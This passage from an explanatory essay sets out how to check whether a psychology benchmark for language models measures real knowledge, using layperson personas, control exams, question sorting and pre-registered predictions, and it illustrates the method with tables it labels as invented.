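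A stronger version of the control adds a persona who has never studied geography. The first row below repeats the scores above, and the scores in the second row are also invented.

| Role | Psychology | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Never studied psychology | 70% | 71% |
| Never studied geography | 77% | 64% |

Each persona does worse than the other in the subject it hasn't studied. Both personas are ignorant of one subject and both take both exams, so neither a general loss of effort nor a difference in difficulty between the exams can produce this pattern. Salewski and colleagues applied the same logic when they collected descriptions of birds and cars from ornithologist and mechanic personas.

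### When the model only obeys

A domain-specific drop may still have a cause other than missing knowledge. Lin warns of "instruction contamination", in which a prompt's wording produces compliance and hides the tendency a researcher wants to measure. For example, if a prompt asks how a highly conscientious person would organise their week, the answer mainly shows whether the model can follow the instruction.

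A layperson prompt has the same weakness, since a model may deliberately miss psychology questions to fit the role. It would still answer the geography questions as usual, so the control benchmark would not reveal the problem. Even the exam whose right answer is always the longest option would show a domain-specific drop.

One easy test for this, which no one seems to have published, is to mark the right option with an asterisk and explain the mark in the prompt. A layperson who can see the answer needs no psychology, so a model playing one faithfully should score close to 100%. If the model still does worse as a layperson than as the irrelevant persona, it is making deliberate mistakes or getting the format wrong. A perfect score is weaker evidence, because a model could copy marked answers and still make deliberate mistakes when nothing is marked.

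Asking the model about its role is no substitute for testing its behaviour, as with the personas that denied knowing a product. The models that Ren and colleagues tested correctly answered that they had no colour preference, but colour labels on the brochures changed the measured effect of risk appetite by 25.5 points in simulated investment decisions.

### Sorting questions by what laypeople know

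The builder can also use the everyday questions in the psychology exam as a control. A model that plays a layperson faithfully should lose points mainly on technical questions, like the one about Bloom, and few on everyday ones, like the one about the man washing fruit. A model that is only making less effort should lose about as many points on both.

In this invented example, half of the questions are technical and half are everyday. Both kinds of layperson score 70% overall, so only their separate scores on technical and everyday questions distinguish them.

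| Role | Everyday questions | Technical questions | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant persona | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Layperson who lacks the knowledge | 78% | 62% | 70% |
| Layperson who makes less effort | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Sorting the questions requires real laypeople's answers, since a question that looks technical to a psychologist may be easy to guess. *Adults' Knowledge of General Psychology* shows that such data are not hard to get. It tested 336 people with no formal training in psychology on 106 textbook questions. They averaged 56%, only just above chance, and those about to start a psychology degree did no better than the rest.

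Laypeople can also be confidently wrong. Furnham and Rawles, in *What do Prospective Psychology Students Know About the Subject?*, gave 150 people a test of common misconceptions. Fewer than a fifth chose the right answer on 25 of the questions, nearly 40% of the test. Questions like these are especially useful for checking a persona because a layperson who believes the myth will choose one particular wrong option, while a model that guesses or picks wrong options at random will spread its answers more widely.

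The two groups of questions should be equally easy for the model before it takes on the role, as in the table. If the model is already less reliable on the technical facts, any distraction will lower its score more on those questions, and carelessness will look like a layperson's ignorance. Matching the groups should be feasible, since questions that are hard for people are often not hard for models.

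Test designers look for differential item functioning to check measurement invariance one question at a time, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) did for stronger and weaker students. It is a warning of possible bias in an ordinary exam, but the builder of a persona check hopes to find something like it, with scores on the technical questions falling further than the overall drop would predict.

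The closest existing test of this idea, *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, found little support for it. It gave 42 models low-, medium- and high-proficiency roles on English reading questions. Only 8 models scored in the expected order, and about 7 would have done so by chance if the roles had no effect. How much the roles affected a question was also unrelated to how well that question separates strong students from weak ones (correlation −0.04).

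Those prompts were deliberately short, and a reader can find the answer to a reading question in the passage, so a knowledge exam might give a better result. When the researchers used the 42 models as test-takers, with no roles, the questions that separated strong models from weak ones were to some extent those that separate students, with a correlation of 0.21. When they used one model in four versions, three with roles and one without, the correlation was about zero. A builder with access to many models might learn more from comparing them than from asking one to play several people.

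### More wordings, more models and fixed predictions

The builder should also write several versions of each role's sentence and treat both the versions and the questions as samples. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that the choice of prompt can also materially change a leaderboard.

Lin recommends combining the change being studied with changes that should make no difference, such as reordering the options or changing the style of their labels. Here, that means testing each description of a layperson with every layout. If the score drops with only some layouts, domain knowledge is unlikely to be the cause.

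The choice of models can also determine the result. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four American and four Chinese models on political prompts and other harmful ones, using the same kind of subtraction as the control benchmark. The estimated difference was 18.4 points with all eight models and −0.9 without GPT-4o and Gemini. Neither estimate was statistically significant, but a reader who saw only the first could easily have taken it for a large effect.

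Most research on personas has used few models. *Principled Personas* reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, 15 of which tested only OpenAI's models. Lin advises treating results from fewer than about five models as describing only those models.

With so many roles, wordings and models, some comparison will probably give the hoped-for result by chance. The builder can guard against this by refining the prompts on a small set of questions, then publishing the final prompts and predictions before running the rest. Two predictions would be enough, namely that the psychology score falls further than the control score and that scores fall further on technical questions than on everyday ones. The Holm procedure, which Lin suggests for a short list of tests, would require the smaller of the two p-values to be below 2.5% and then the larger to be below 5%. The builder should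 also report any prompts tried and dropped.

### What each result would allow a builder to conclude

The conclusions a builder can draw from the score depend on whether separate evidence shows that the persona is faithful. This evidence should come from other psychology questions that real laypeople have answered, and it should show that the persona gets similar questions right and chooses similar wrong options. It would be circular to use the new exam to show that the persona is faithful and then use the persona to show that the exam is valid.

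A model playing a persona could pass this test by predicting which questions a layperson would miss and then missing them on purpose. Its scores would look right on both the control exam and the sorted questions, but they would mainly reflect its predictions about which questions need training. The builder would still need the options-only test to catch an exam that gives its answers away.

The builder can test how often the design passes bad exams by running it on deliberately flawed ones, such as an exam where the longest option is always right. In the invented Bayes' rule example, a bad exam had a 0.6 chance of passing a simple persona check. If many flawed exams also pass the stronger check, the extra controls have achieved little.

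The table assumes that the builder has used the matched prompts and the control exam.

| Result | Persona fidelity shown on other questions | Persona fidelity not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology score falls further than the control score | The exam probably depends at least partly on knowledge that laypeople lack. It may still cover the field poorly or fail to predict how a model would do in practice. | The prompt changed how the model answers psychology questions. The mistakes may be deliberate, so this is weak evidence about the exam. |
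| Psychology score does not fall further | The exam may reward common sense, give its answers away or contain questions that the model has memorised. It may also be too easy or too hard to show a difference. | The model may have ignored the role. This is almost no evidence about the exam. |
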